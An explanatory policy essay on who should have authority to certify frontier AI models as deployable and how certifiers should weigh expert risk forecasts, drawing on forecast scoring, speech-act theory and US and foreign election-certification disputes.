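# Who should certify AI systems as deployable, and how certifiers should use expert forecasts

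## Forecasts, evaluations and certificates

Before a company deploys a powerful AI model, experts inside or outside the company test it and estimate what could go wrong. Somebody must then have the authority to decide whether to deploy it. In fields such as medicine and aviation, the law gives that authority to a public body, which issues an approval, a certificate or a licence. For the most capable AI models, it is still an open question who should have this authority and how closely they should follow the experts' test results and estimates.

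Suppose an outside evaluator studies a new model for six weeks and reports a 2 per cent chance per year that the model, once released, will contribute to a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills more than a thousand people. The developer wants to release the model on Monday, and the question is whether it may.

Even an accurate forecast of a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe doesn't settle whether to release the model. Two officials can both accept the figure and still disagree, because one expects the model's medical research to save far more lives than the model endangers, while the other thinks no company should run a one-in-fifty risk with strangers' lives. The 2 per cent is also a conditional forecast, which estimates the risk if the model is released and needs to be compared with the risk if it is held back. If a rival will release a similar model next month, holding this one back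 might only lower the danger to 1.9 per cent. The time span matters too, because at 2 per cent every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent.

The officials in the thought experiment lack a risk threshold, the level of estimated risk above which the decision changes, and someone with the right to set it. Britain has the same problem. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, and the first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

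### From test results to probabilities

An evaluation is a test or study of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. A forecast is a stated probability that a specified event will happen by a specified date. The two are easy to confuse because the same team may supply both.

Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), a state research body renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, described several kinds of evaluation. Automated question sets test a model's abilities broadly but not deeply. In red-teaming, experts spend time testing the model and trying to break its safeguards. Human uplift studies compare what people can do with the model against what they can do with existing tools such as internet search. Agent evaluations test systems that plan and act over many steps. In one of the institute's automated exercises, language models'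 accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2021 and 2023. These figures measure performance on exam questions, not the probability of a real-world event.

Getting from such a result to the 2 per cent in the example requires an account of how the harm would come about: who would want to misuse the model, what they lack now, how much of that the model supplies, and what else might stop them. The AI Security Institute calls this risk modelling. Its October 2024 post, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, says that evaluators cannot translate their results into "actual assessments of risks" without it. The post also warns that factors outside the AI system affect the risk, so tests of the system alone cannot determine the number. The 2 per cent therefore depends heavily on judgement, even when the tests are excellent.

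### How to score a forecaster

If the catastrophe comes in the first year, an evaluator who gave it a 2 per cent chance was not necessarily wrong, since events with that probability happen about one time in fifty. A single outcome can refute a probability forecast only if the forecast was 0 or 1, so statisticians judge forecasters over many forecasts.

One way to judge forecasters is by their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Another measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across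 their forecasts, and lower scores are better.

Say that ten models go on sale and one of them causes a serious incident within the year. Three forecasters gave their numbers beforehand:

| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for every model | Yes | (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09 |
| 50% for two models, one of which has the incident; 0% for the other eight | Yes | (0.25 + 0.25) / 10 = 0.05 |
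| 0% for every model | No | 1 / 10 = 0.10 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the one who singled out two models scores much better because those forecasts separate the risky models from the rest. A forecast of 10 per cent for every model is of little use to anyone choosing between them.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but reports *q*, their expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. So a forecaster who cares only about the score does best by reporting what they believe.

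The score is nearly useless for rare disasters, though. The third forecaster in the table, who saw no danger anywhere, did barely worse than the first. With a 2 per cent risk, the gap nearly disappears. Over fifty model-years with one catastrophe, a forecaster who always said 2 per cent would have an average score of 0.0196, and one who always said zero would have 0.0200. Most records will also contain no catastrophe. If the true risk is 2 per cent a year and the years are independent, there is a two-in-three chance that twenty model-years will pass without one (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Anyone who relies on the evaluator's 2 per cent therefore has to trust a record built on more common events, such as whether models reach a given test score by a given date, and assume that skill at forecasting those carries over to catastrophes.

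### What a certificate changes

Certification is an official declaration that something meets a requirement, and the declaration changes that thing's legal or institutional status. The certifier is the person or body whose declaration has this effect. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), defines certification only as an independent body's statement that a system meets criteria fixed in advance. NTIA sensibly concluded that an independent evaluation has to come before a certificate. Its definition suits voluntary seals of quality, which buyers can ignore, but it leaves out the change of status, which is the main reason it matters who the certifier is.

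Accreditation, auditing, certification and licensing are different jobs. Suppose a country used all four to control the model in the example. A national body accredits the evaluator by inspecting its laboratory and staff and declaring them competent to test AI models. The evaluator then audits the developer by checking its records to see whether it followed its own security rules, and lists the findings. (Developers can also audit themselves, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes.) The certifier uses the audit and the test results to declare that the model meets the legal requirement. A licence is permission to do what the law otherwise forbids, in this case to release the model. NTIA treated mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing, and the two are equivalent where no one may release a model without a certificate.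 But a certificate doesn't always give permission. A car can pass its roadworthiness test, for example, even if its owner has no licence to drive it.

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin separated utterances that describe something from utterances that do something, a useful way to distinguish the evaluator's report from the certifier's signature. When the person chosen to name a ship breaks a bottle on the hull and says the name, those words name the ship rather than describe its naming. Austin held that such utterances are neither true nor false, but that they can misfire. For example, if a stranger grabs the bottle, smashes it on the hull and shouts another name, the ship does not have that name.

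John Searle refined this in "A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts" (1975). An assertion should fit the world as it already is, whereas a successful declaration brings about what it announces. When the chair declares the meeting closed, it is closed. Searle also saw that some declarations contain an assertion. A baseball umpire who calls a runner out is reporting what happened at the base, but the call also makes the runner out for the purposes of the game, even if the umpire is mistaken.

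A certificate for an AI model states that the model meets a requirement and gives permission to deploy it. The permission can stand even when the statement is false, so a certificate can fail in ways that a forecast can't. If the tests missed a dangerous capability, the certificate is wrong but still in force. If the evaluator's chief scientist writes "approved for release" in an email, the email has no legal effect, however good the science, because the scientist has no authority to approve anything. If the certifier skipped a hearing required by statute, a court may declare the certificate void even though the model is safe. And if someone finds a new way around the safeguards after certification, the certifier can revoke the certificate.

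Nobody can revoke a forecast in that sense. The evaluator can publish a new number in March, but the 2 per cent forecast from January stays on the record and still counts towards the Brier score. Anyone can also issue a forecast without official authority, and a student's may turn out to be more accurate than the government's.

How much choice the certifier has is a separate matter. The law may impose a ministerial duty, which requires the certifier to sign once stated conditions hold, or grant a discretionary power, which lets the certifier judge whether to act. Officials who certify elections commonly have a ministerial duty.

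### Authority on paper and in practice

The person who signs a certificate may not control the decision to issue it. The standard account of this is "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. It distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Whoever supplies the information may have real authority.

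In their model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose among projects, some of them so bad that nobody would pick one at random. Each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The boss succeeds with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss succeeds, they pick the project they prefer. If only the subordinate succeeds, the boss accepts the subordinate's proposal, because their interests overlap enough to make it better than doing nothing. The subordinate therefore controls the outcome with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, without having the right to decide.

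In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the certifier is the boss and the evaluator is the subordinate. If the certifier's small staff can form their own view on one model in five, and the evaluator reaches a view on nine in ten, then the evaluator controls 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, of the decisions, even though the certifier signs every certificate. Hiring more staff for the certifier would shift the balance, but it would also weaken the evaluator's incentive to investigate, because a well-informed boss overrules more often. A certifier who checks everything may therefore end up with less diligent advisers. Aghion and Tirole were writing about firms, and the analogy is imperfect because an evaluator with a scientific reputation to protect has reasons to work that don't depend on getting its way.

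An adviser can also steer a decision before making a recommendation, by choosing the tests and their computing budget. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the AI Security Institute's warning that evaluations with small computing budgets can lead developers and policymakers to underestimate a model, and so distort decisions about its release. In the made-up case, tests with a smaller computing budget might have produced a figure of 0.5 per cent, and the officials would have had much less to argue about.

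### Who decides today

The developer usually certifies its own AI systems as deployable, following release procedures that it writes itself and that differ from company to company. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies that have published their own policies for managing severe risks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* notes that these internal frameworks triggered stronger protections when recent models crossed capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

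Government evaluators have mostly accepted this. In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute called itself an independent evaluator and "not a regulator". It said that its goal was not to designate any system as "safe", offered no warranty that its feedback was accurate, and disclaimed responsibility for the release decisions of the companies whose systems it tested. In October 2024, it added that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification. Better science could remove that obstacle, but the institute would still lack legal authority, which only Parliament can grant.

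The AI Security Institute still says in substance that it is not a regulator, though its wording has changed. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which the institute published on 12 October, says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wants to contribute expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards. The sentence "AISI is not a regulator" appeared again in November 2026, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote it. Ministers have kept to the same position. When asked in the House of Lords whether the government planned to add binding regulatory functions to the institute's advisory role, Baroness Lloyd of Effra announced no such plan (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In April 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan described the role as building an evidence base "to inform government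 decision making" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The refusal to call systems safe is harder to trace after 2024, but the institute has hardly grown more confident. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), it said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. The AI Security Institute's list of posts up to late October 2026 also looks like an evaluator's output, with test results, tools, partnerships and an incident report, but no approvals. One post reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyber-attacks from start to finish. That result is informative about the model's abilities but does not indicate whether OpenAI may sell it.

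The institute still has some real authority, though it is informal and depends on the companies' consent. Narayan said that it had tested more than 30 models and that its findings lead to changes in models before deployment. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists help with companies' "risk‑aware deployment decisions" among the uses of its findings. But the institute cannot compel anyone to hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, so a developer that expects an unfavourable result can decline to have its model tested.

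That part may change. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that a clause the government proposed in October 2026 for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems. A right to test would secure the evaluator's access, but somebody would still have to decide whether 2 per cent is too much. The Commons committee says the government must decide which risks society should accept, with accountability to Parliament and advice from researchers.

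## How elections separate projected winners from certified ones

In American elections, journalists usually announce the winner within hours of the polls closing, and officials certify the winner weeks later. Only the certification has legal force. This division has a long record of wrong calls, late decisions and officials who refused to sign, so it helps show what happens when one group judges the facts and another makes them official. Elections are easier to judge than AI in one respect, because the ballots already exist when journalists make their estimate and can be recounted, whereas an evaluator's 2 per cent estimate concerns a catastrophe that may never happen.

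### From the first count to the certificate

Alaska voted for a US senator on 3 November 2026. The main candidates were the Republican incumbent, Dan Sullivan, and the Democrat Mary Peltola. A retired teacher also called Dan Sullivan was on the ballot. Alaska uses ranked-choice voting. If nobody wins a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the weakest candidates and transfer their votes.

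The totals on television that night were unofficial. No federal agency adds up the votes and declares a winner, so the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, has done so since the mid-nineteenth century, according to Meir's *How does AP call races?*. Its reporters collect results from the local officials who count the ballots. The pace can reach 21,000 updates an hour in a general election, according to PBS's *How and why the AP declares winners on election night*.

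A race call is a news organisation's declaration that a candidate has won. The AP's staff call a race once they are certain that no trailing candidate can catch up. The agency doesn't name "likely" or "apparent" winners, according to MPR News' *FAQ* (2024). NBC's analysts must be at least 99.5 per cent confident before they project a winner, as NBC New York explains, which means accepting up to one error in 200. The officials with the 2 per cent forecast had no threshold of this kind. The AP declared winners in more than 5,000 contested races in 2020. Anyone who made 5,000 calls at exactly 99.5 per cent confidence should expect 25 mistakes, but most races are so lopsided that the callers are far surer than that.

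In Alaska the AP waited two weeks to call the race for Peltola. When it did, at 10.19 p.m. Eastern time on 17 November, she led by 144,302 votes to 131,844 with about 99 per cent counted. The blog post *AP Makes the Call in Alaska* (2026) complained that no other outcome had been plausible for at least three days. Only about 1,800 ballots remained, and by the blog's calculation Peltola would have won even if the senator had received all of them and every vote cast for the two minor candidates. But a news organisation loses much more from a wrong call than from a late one, so it has good reason to be slow.

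The call had no legal force, because no law gives the AP a part in choosing senators. Decision Desk HQ, which also calls races, tells its readers that elections aren't officially decided until the relevant officials certify the winners. If the AP had named Sullivan by mistake, Peltola would still have been entitled to the seat. Hanson (2026) noted in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* that the result remained unofficial that night. Officials could still add absentee and questioned ballots.

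The canvass is the official check that turns running vote totals into final ones. Officials compare the number of ballots with the number of people who voted, decide which disputed ballots count, and correct copying errors. Alaska's certified totals were 144,583 for Peltola and 132,022 for Sullivan, 281 and 178 more than when the race was called.

Alaska certified the result on 23 November, two days ahead of its target. *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified* (Gooding, 2026) explains that certification also started the period for challenges. Candidates had until 28 November to request a recount, which repeats the count, and until 3 December to file a contest, which asks a court to overturn the result. Sullivan did neither. He had stayed silent for a week after the AP's call, but he conceded the day after certification. *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing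 Election Probes* (Hanson, 2026) quotes his statement: "I accept the results certified by the Division of Elections". The certificate isn't quite final, because the US Constitution makes the Senate the judge of its members' elections.

On 22 October the Justice Department sued to block certification if the senator lost by fewer votes than his namesake received, so that investigators could find out which Sullivan people had meant to vote for. It didn't need to sue the AP, because the AP's call could not seat anyone. Judge Sharon Gleason dismissed the case on 1 November. In *Obama-appointed judge rejects Trump bid to block Alaska Senate results*, Mollman (2026) reports that she found that the voter registration law behind the suit gave the government no right to bring it, and that the government hadn't explained how it could question voters' choices and keep the ballot secret. In *DOJ Drops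 ‘Decoy Dan’ Lawsuit Over Peltola’s Alaska Senate Win*, Hanson (2026) reports that the department appealed, then dropped the case on 19 November because Peltola's majority had made it pointless.

### Florida in 2000

On the night of 7 November 2000, the television networks wrongly called Florida twice. At about 7.50 p.m. Eastern time, a few minutes before polls closed in the state's western panhandle, they began calling it for the Democrat, Al Gore. They withdrew that call about two hours later. Shortly after 2 a.m. they called Florida, and with it the presidency, for the Republican, George W. Bush. Gore telephoned Bush to concede, then phoned again to withdraw his concession. By about 4 a.m. the networks had withdrawn their second call too. The AP had not called the presidency for Bush.

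The networks made the same mistakes because they all relied on data from the Voter News Service, a consortium they owned with the AP. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *The Voter News Service and the 2000 Election Night Calls* criticises the broadcasters for hardly mentioning this, which gave viewers the impression that five networks had independently reached the same conclusions. Five matching calls were little better evidence than one. Part of the second error came from Volusia County, where a faulty memory card had subtracted about 16,000 votes from Gore's total. AI evaluators who all relied on one developer's test data could likewise make the same mistakes.

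Nobody gained or lost an office because of the calls, so separating them from certification worked. The certifier was a bigger problem. Florida's secretary of state, Katherine Harris, was responsible for certifying the result and also co-chaired Bush's campaign in the state. Some counties wanted more time for hand recounts. One section of Florida's election code required Harris to ignore late county returns ("shall"), while another only allowed her to ("may"). A trial judge held that she had discretion, and she used it to refuse the late returns. The Florida Supreme Court then extended the deadline to 26 November, and that evening Harris certified that Bush had won by 537 votes. The US Supreme Court stopped the remaining recounts on 12 December, five weeks after the election.

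### The agency that waited in 2020

A new president's staff need offices, money and access to government departments long before the inauguration. Under the Presidential Transition Act of 1963, they could get them only after the head of the General Services Administration, the agency that manages federal property, had "ascertained" the apparent winner. This decision had immediate legal effects but usually came before the states had certified their results, so the administrator had to rely on other information. In most elections the administrator followed news organisations' projections within a day or so, which gave those organisations considerable influence over the transition, though no formal authority.

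In 2020 that custom broke down. The main news organisations called the presidency for Joe Biden on 7 November, but Donald Trump disputed the result. The administrator, Emily Murphy, whom Trump had appointed, made no ascertainment until 23 November, 16 days later. Until then Biden's team had no access to departments' staff or to the more than $6 million in transition funds. In her letter to Biden, Murphy complained, with some justification, that the act gave her no standard for deciding. The statute doesn't include the AP's standard of certainty or NBC's 99.5 per cent, and administrators had followed the news organisations' calls only out of habit.

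Congress changed the rule in December 2022. If more than one candidate has not conceded five days after the election, each now gets transition support until the certified returns and court cases make the result clear. The administrator no longer has to pick a winner early. Supporting two transition teams costs more than supporting one, but the expense is small compared with the risk of an unprepared government, and helping the eventual loser for a few weeks does little harm.

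The same package of laws limited the vice-president to "solely ministerial duties" during Congress's final count of presidential electors' votes. In January 2021 Trump had pressed Vice-President Mike Pence, who presided over the count, to reject some states' electors, but Pence refused.

### Venezuela in 2024, and counts by outsiders

Shortly after midnight on 29 July 2024, Venezuela's National Electoral Council declared that President Nicolás Maduro had won re-election with 51 per cent of the vote. It never published the results by polling station. But Venezuelan voting machines print a tally sheet when the polls close, and party witnesses can take copies. The opposition gathered more than four-fifths of these sheets and posted scans online. By its count, Edmundo González had beaten Maduro by about 67 per cent to 30.

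Outsiders could check that claim because the opposition had published its evidence. The AP processed nearly 24,000 of the sheets, covering 79 per cent of the machines, and found 6.89 million votes for González and 3.13 million for Maduro. A United Nations panel of experts reported that announcing a winner without detailed results had no precedent in contemporary democratic elections. Venezuela's highest court, which the government controlled, still endorsed the declaration in August, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025.

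The opposition ran a parallel vote count, in which people outside the election authority add up the results. Some groups try to cover every polling station. In the Philippines in 1986, volunteers from the citizens' group NAMFREL found Corazon Aquino ahead while the official count favoured Ferdinand Marcos. The legislature declared Marcos the winner anyway, but mass protests and a revolt in the army drove him out within days.

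A cheaper method is to send observers to a random sample of polling stations and estimate the national result from what they record. Suppose a candidate's share of the vote varies between stations with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and observers report from 1,000 stations of roughly equal size. The standard error is then 15/√1,000, or about 0.47 points, and the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.9 points either way. That is precise enough for a result like Venezuela's, where the volunteer project AltaVista used a sample and put González at about 66 per cent, close to the opposition's figure.

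Sampling is much less conclusive in a close race. After Kenya's presidential election of August 2022, four of the seven electoral commissioners disowned the result their chairman declared. William Ruto had 50.49 per cent of the official vote, barely above the 50 per cent he needed to avoid a run-off. A Kenyan observer group's sample gave him 50.7 per cent, with a margin of error of 2.1 points, which was consistent with both the official total and a run-off. Kenya's Supreme Court upheld the result three weeks after the declaration. No parallel count of any size can show whether officials turned away legitimate voters or thugs frightened them off.

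### Officials who would not sign

Venezuela's certifiers declared a result without showing the evidence for it. In the United States since 2020, the usual problem has instead been that officials decline to certify totals that anyone can see.

| Dispute | Who held back the certificate | Stated ground | How it ended | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayne County, Michigan, 2020 | Two of four county canvassers | Detroit's voter lists and ballot counts didn't match | Both changed their votes; no court order | About three hours |
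| Otero County, New Mexico, 2022 | All three county commissioners | Distrust of the voting machines | State supreme court ordered them to certify | Four days |
| Cochise County, Arizona, 2022 | Two of three county supervisors | Doubts about the laboratories that tested the machines | State trial court ordered them to certify that day | Three days |
| North Carolina Supreme Court seat, 2024–25 | State courts, at the losing candidate's request | Allegedly ineligible ballots | Federal court ordered the state board to certify | Six months after the election |
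| Six Colorado counties, 2026 | Republican members of county boards | Mostly unstated; in Boulder, too little power to verify | Other members outvoted them; no court order | None |

The Wayne County discrepancies were real but small, a few hundred votes in a state that Biden won by about 154,000. The two Republican canvassers dropped their opposition and voted to certify after hours of angry public comment. They tried to withdraw their votes the next day, but it was too late. Two years later, Michigan's voters amended the state constitution to make certification a "ministerial, clerical, nondiscretionary duty".

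In Otero County, the state's chief election official asked for a writ of mandamus, a court order that compels an official to perform a legal duty. Courts can grant one quickly when the duty is ministerial, because the judge only has to check whether the conditions for signing hold. If the official has discretion, a court can usually order them to decide but can't tell them what to decide. The New Mexico Supreme Court issued its order two days after the commissioners refused to certify, and two of the three then complied. The third, Couy Griffin, voted no again, citing "my gut feeling and my own intuition".

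The Cochise supervisors questioned whether the laboratories that had tested the county's voting machines held valid accreditation, although state officials had already shown them that the laboratories did. Both supervisors who voted for delay were Republicans, but if the county's roughly 47,000 votes had been left out of the statewide total, a Republican would probably have lost a seat in Congress. One of the two supervisors, Peggy Judd, later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for failing to perform her duty as an election officer.

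Georgia's dispute began when three conservative members of the State Election Board pushed through seven new rules in August and September 2024, although the state's attorney general had warned that they probably wouldn't survive in court (Georgia Recorder, 2025). One rule required county boards to make a "reasonable inquiry" before certifying, and another let their members examine all election documents. The three members told the public that the changes would make results more accurate, according to WUGA (2025). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that critics feared county officials would use the inquiry as an excuse to reject an outcome. County boards have about a week to certify, and the rule didn't define when an inquiry was complete.

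JURIST's *Georgia Supreme Court declines effort to reinstate invalid election rules* (2024) reports that a trial judge, Thomas Cox, declared all seven rules void in October 2024 and that the Georgia Supreme Court declined to speed up the appeal. As a result, the rules did not apply to the presidential election. The court ruled on 10 June 2025, ten months after the board adopted the inquiry rule. It struck down four of the seven rules, including both on certification, and upheld one on surveillance of ballot drop boxes. According to the League of Women Voters, it sent the other two back to the trial court to settle who had the right to challenge them.

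The justices relied on the principle that a legislature may not hand its lawmaking power to an agency, according to State Court Report's *Republican National Committee v. Eternal Vigilance Action, Inc*. In doing so, they overruled a 35-year-old precedent that had given state agencies broad authority, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia high court rejects election boards rules for hand counts and inquiries* (2025) reports. So the board couldn't give certifiers more power to make inquiries than the legislature had granted them.

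In a separate case, Julie Adams, a Republican on the Fulton County board who had abstained from certifying a primary, argued that Georgia's existing law already left room for judgement. In October 2024 Judge Robert McBurney ruled that no board member may refuse to certify or abstain under any circumstance. Members who find fraud must report it to the district attorney and certify anyway. The state's appeals court agreed in July 2025 that certification is mandatory, pointing out that the statute uses the word "shall" seven times (Niesse, 2025, *Georgia appeals court rules election boards must certify results*). The judges also said the law allows a review of documents before certification only when there are more votes than voters or ballots, and sent the details back to the lower court.

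In North Carolina, courts stopped the state board of elections from certifying a winner it was willing to certify. Justice Allison Riggs, a Democrat, kept her seat on the state supreme court by 734 votes in November 2024, and two recounts confirmed her lead. Her Republican opponent, Jefferson Griffin, asked to have more than 65,000 ballots removed, most of them from people whose registration records lacked a driving-licence or Social Security number. He had no proof that those voters were ineligible. The board rejected his protests, but in January 2025 the state supreme court barred it from certifying the result. In April the court let most of the ballots stand but put thousands of overseas voters' ballots in doubt. On 5 May a federal judge, Richard Myers, ruled that the state could not change voting rules after people had voted. Griffin conceded two days later, and Riggs received her certificate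 on 13 May, 189 days after the election.

The refusals to certify after the November 2026 midterms were mostly symbolic. Robinson (2026) explains in *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results* that a Colorado county board needs only a majority of signatures, and that the state certified its results on 27 November. Some refusers gave little reason. The Republican chair in Jefferson County refused because he couldn't get an answer to a question, which he didn't describe. Arapahoe County's refuser gave no public explanation. When asked about a similar refusal in the summer, he had replied, "I don't need to give you an answer."

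In Texas, the Republican Party of Potter County sued on 27 October to stop the state from certifying the election unless officials counted every paper ballot by hand. Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk, a Trump appointee, dismissed the case 28 days later. *Trump-appointed judge tosses Texas GOP lawsuit seeking to block election certification* (Rivas, 2026) reports that he called the hacking claims "speculation layered on speculation" and found that the plaintiffs had suffered no concrete injury. The Democratic lawyer Marc Elias founded Democracy Docket, the outlet Rivas writes for, but the quotation comes from the ruling.

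In a Miami case the same month, the problem was that one person had acted as both race caller and election official. The local official had already said that the Republican candidate had won, but a federal judge decided that this wasn't enough to keep the official out of the recount (Hausmann, 2026, *Miami election official who already said GOP candidate won can help*). An early opinion about the winner need not bias a count, but it gives the losing side an obvious reason to distrust the result.

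### The argument for a ministerial duty

American courts have mostly treated certification as a ministerial duty since the nineteenth century. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. An election certificate states that the totals are the correct sum of the official returns. It doesn't state that nobody broke the law.
2. Finding out whether people voted illegally or somebody tampered with a machine takes evidence, such as the ballots themselves, expert analysis and sworn testimony.
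3. Auditors, recount officials and courts can obtain that evidence. A county board, often made up of party representatives or local politicians, usually can't, and it has only days to act.
4. Recounts and court contests often can't begin until officials certify, so a refusal delays the proceedings that could settle the doubt.
5. A court can set aside a mistaken certificate, whereas a refusal, if it stands, costs every voter in the county their vote.

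If all five premises are true, the certifier should sign once the returns are complete and the totals are correct, and should raise any doubts about the election elsewhere. The *Petitioners Trial Brief* (2024), filed by opponents of two of the Georgia rules, relies mainly on the first and third. It defines certification as "confirmation of the accurate tabulation of the votes cast" and argues that the inquiry rule would displace recounts and contests that courts already supervise.

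The first premise is true only where the legislature has enacted it, since a statute could require the certifier to vouch for much more. But a narrow certificate makes the duty enforceable, because a judge can quickly check a sum. Nobody has yet stated the conditions for releasing an AI model as precisely.

The presidential election of 1876 gives the third premise some support. Louisiana's returning board could throw out votes from places where it found intimidation. Samuel Tilden, the Democrat, led the state's first returns by more than 6,000 votes. The all-Republican board discarded about 15,000 votes, most of them Democratic, and gave the state and eventually the presidency to Rutherford Hayes. White Democrats had used violence to keep Black Republicans from voting, so the board had a real wrong to address. But its members chose which votes to discard with the presidency at stake, and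 nobody could tell how far they followed the evidence.

The third premise is weaker where courts dismiss cases before examining the evidence. Kacsmaryk dismissed the Texas suit because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the concrete personal injury a federal court requires before hearing a claim. His opinion suggests that they would have lost on the evidence too. Still, telling a worried official to leave doubts to the courts is a poor answer if no court will consider them.

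The fifth premise depends on how much time there is, because a certificate that a court could correct in principle may be final in practice if time runs out. The North Carolina challenge took half a year, though Riggs kept serving in the seat meanwhile. A presidential election leaves about six weeks before the electors vote, which was too short to finish Florida's recounts in 2000.

### The rubber-stamp objection

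David Brown, a Republican on the Boulder County board who refused to sign in 2026, put the case against ministerial certification well. "Certification implies confidence. Confidence implies verification," he wrote, and the board had no power to verify much of what it was certifying. He wanted to examine ballot custody, signature checks and software security. *Local Colorado officials won't certify midterms, showing denialism's hold on GOP* (Hausmann, 2026) reports that he did not claim to have proof of any fault, but objected that officials were in effect telling the board "trust us". His local party added that the risk-limiting audit, a check of randomly chosen paper ballots against the machine count, had covered only races with wide margins.

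Brown is right that the public learns little about what certifiers think from a mandatory signature. If certifiers cannot lawfully refuse, the signature would appear whether or not the election was sound. A certifier who has examined very little may also make an election seem more credible than the checks justify.

The usual reply is that he took the certificate to mean more than it does. William Mast, who runs elections in Arapahoe County, told Robinson that the board's job was to verify the accuracy of the results and that the concerns he had heard went beyond it. On this view, the board checks the arithmetic, while other people are responsible for the software. The board's members can still catch a missing batch of ballots or a miscopied total. Their signatures also set a date from which the loser can seek a recount or go to court.

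This answers the charge that signing is dishonest, but not the complaint that too little was checked. If Boulder's audit was too narrow, the legislature should require a broader one before the next election. Refusing to sign afterwards adds no checking, and it would punish voters for a gap in the law they didn't create. Officials can publicly record their doubts and still certify. The narrow reading also works only if the returns are public. In Venezuela, a duty to certify the correct sum would have meant little without the tally sheets, because nobody outside the electoral council could have checked it.

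The hardest case for the ministerial view is a refusal to certify that turned out to be justified. In November 2018 North Carolina's state board of elections declined to certify Republican Mark Harris's apparent 905-vote win in the Ninth Congressional District because it suspected fraud with absentee ballots in Bladen County. The board investigated, used its power to call witnesses, and held a public hearing in February 2019, where people described how a contractor for the Harris campaign had paid them to collect other voters' ballots. Harris eventually agreed that there should be a new election, and the board unanimously ordered one. A board that had to certify whatever the returns showed would have sent him to Congress with the fraud still under investigation.

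But that board, unlike Boulder's, could compel testimony, hear both sides under oath and order a new vote, so it acted much like a court. Its refusal also left the district without a representative until September 2019. The case supports giving discretion to certifiers who can investigate and must then explain their decisions in public, but it offers little support for giving it to officials who have no means of testing their suspicions.

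## The argument for dividing probability from acceptable risk

County officials can certify an election by checking a sum, because the law tells them what to add up. The certifier of an AI model has a forecast but no rule for what to do with it. One popular answer divides the work: experts estimate the chance of harm, and an accountable public body says how much of it is acceptable. The argument goes like this:

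1. Experts know more than other people about how likely an AI model is to cause harm.
2. They have no special standing to say how much risk other people should bear.
3. They can estimate the probability without deciding how much risk is acceptable.
4. A body that answers to the people at risk does have standing to decide for them.

So experts should report probabilities, and the accountable body should set the threshold.

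The second premise appeals to democracy. The philosopher Gregor Betz (2013) argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* that if experts let their moral views shape the findings behind a political decision, a few of them set the collective goals that democratic institutions should set. An expert who knows how many people a pesticide will kill doesn't thereby know whether cheaper food is worth those deaths. Philosophers have argued about the third premise since the 1950s, and most of the problems with the division arise from it.

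### The simplest threshold

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit *B* if no catastrophe follows and a loss *L* if one does, and that holding it back brings neither. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the expected gain from release is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. Release is worthwhile only when this is above zero, which rearranges to

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

The same reasoning applies to any bet. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), uses it for someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, *B* equals *L* and the threshold is one half, so ice with a one-in-five chance of breaking is worth trying.

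If a model would bring $2 billion of benefits and a catastrophe would cost $200 billion, the threshold probability of catastrophe above which a certifier would refuse deployment is 2/202, or about 1 per cent. A stricter certifier, who puts the loss at $400 billion, has a threshold of 2/402, or about 0.5 per cent.

| Forecast of catastrophe | Expected gain from release if *L* is $200 billion | Expected gain if *L* is $400 billion |
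|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $1.39 billion | $0.79 billion |
| 0.7% | $0.59 billion | −$0.81 billion |
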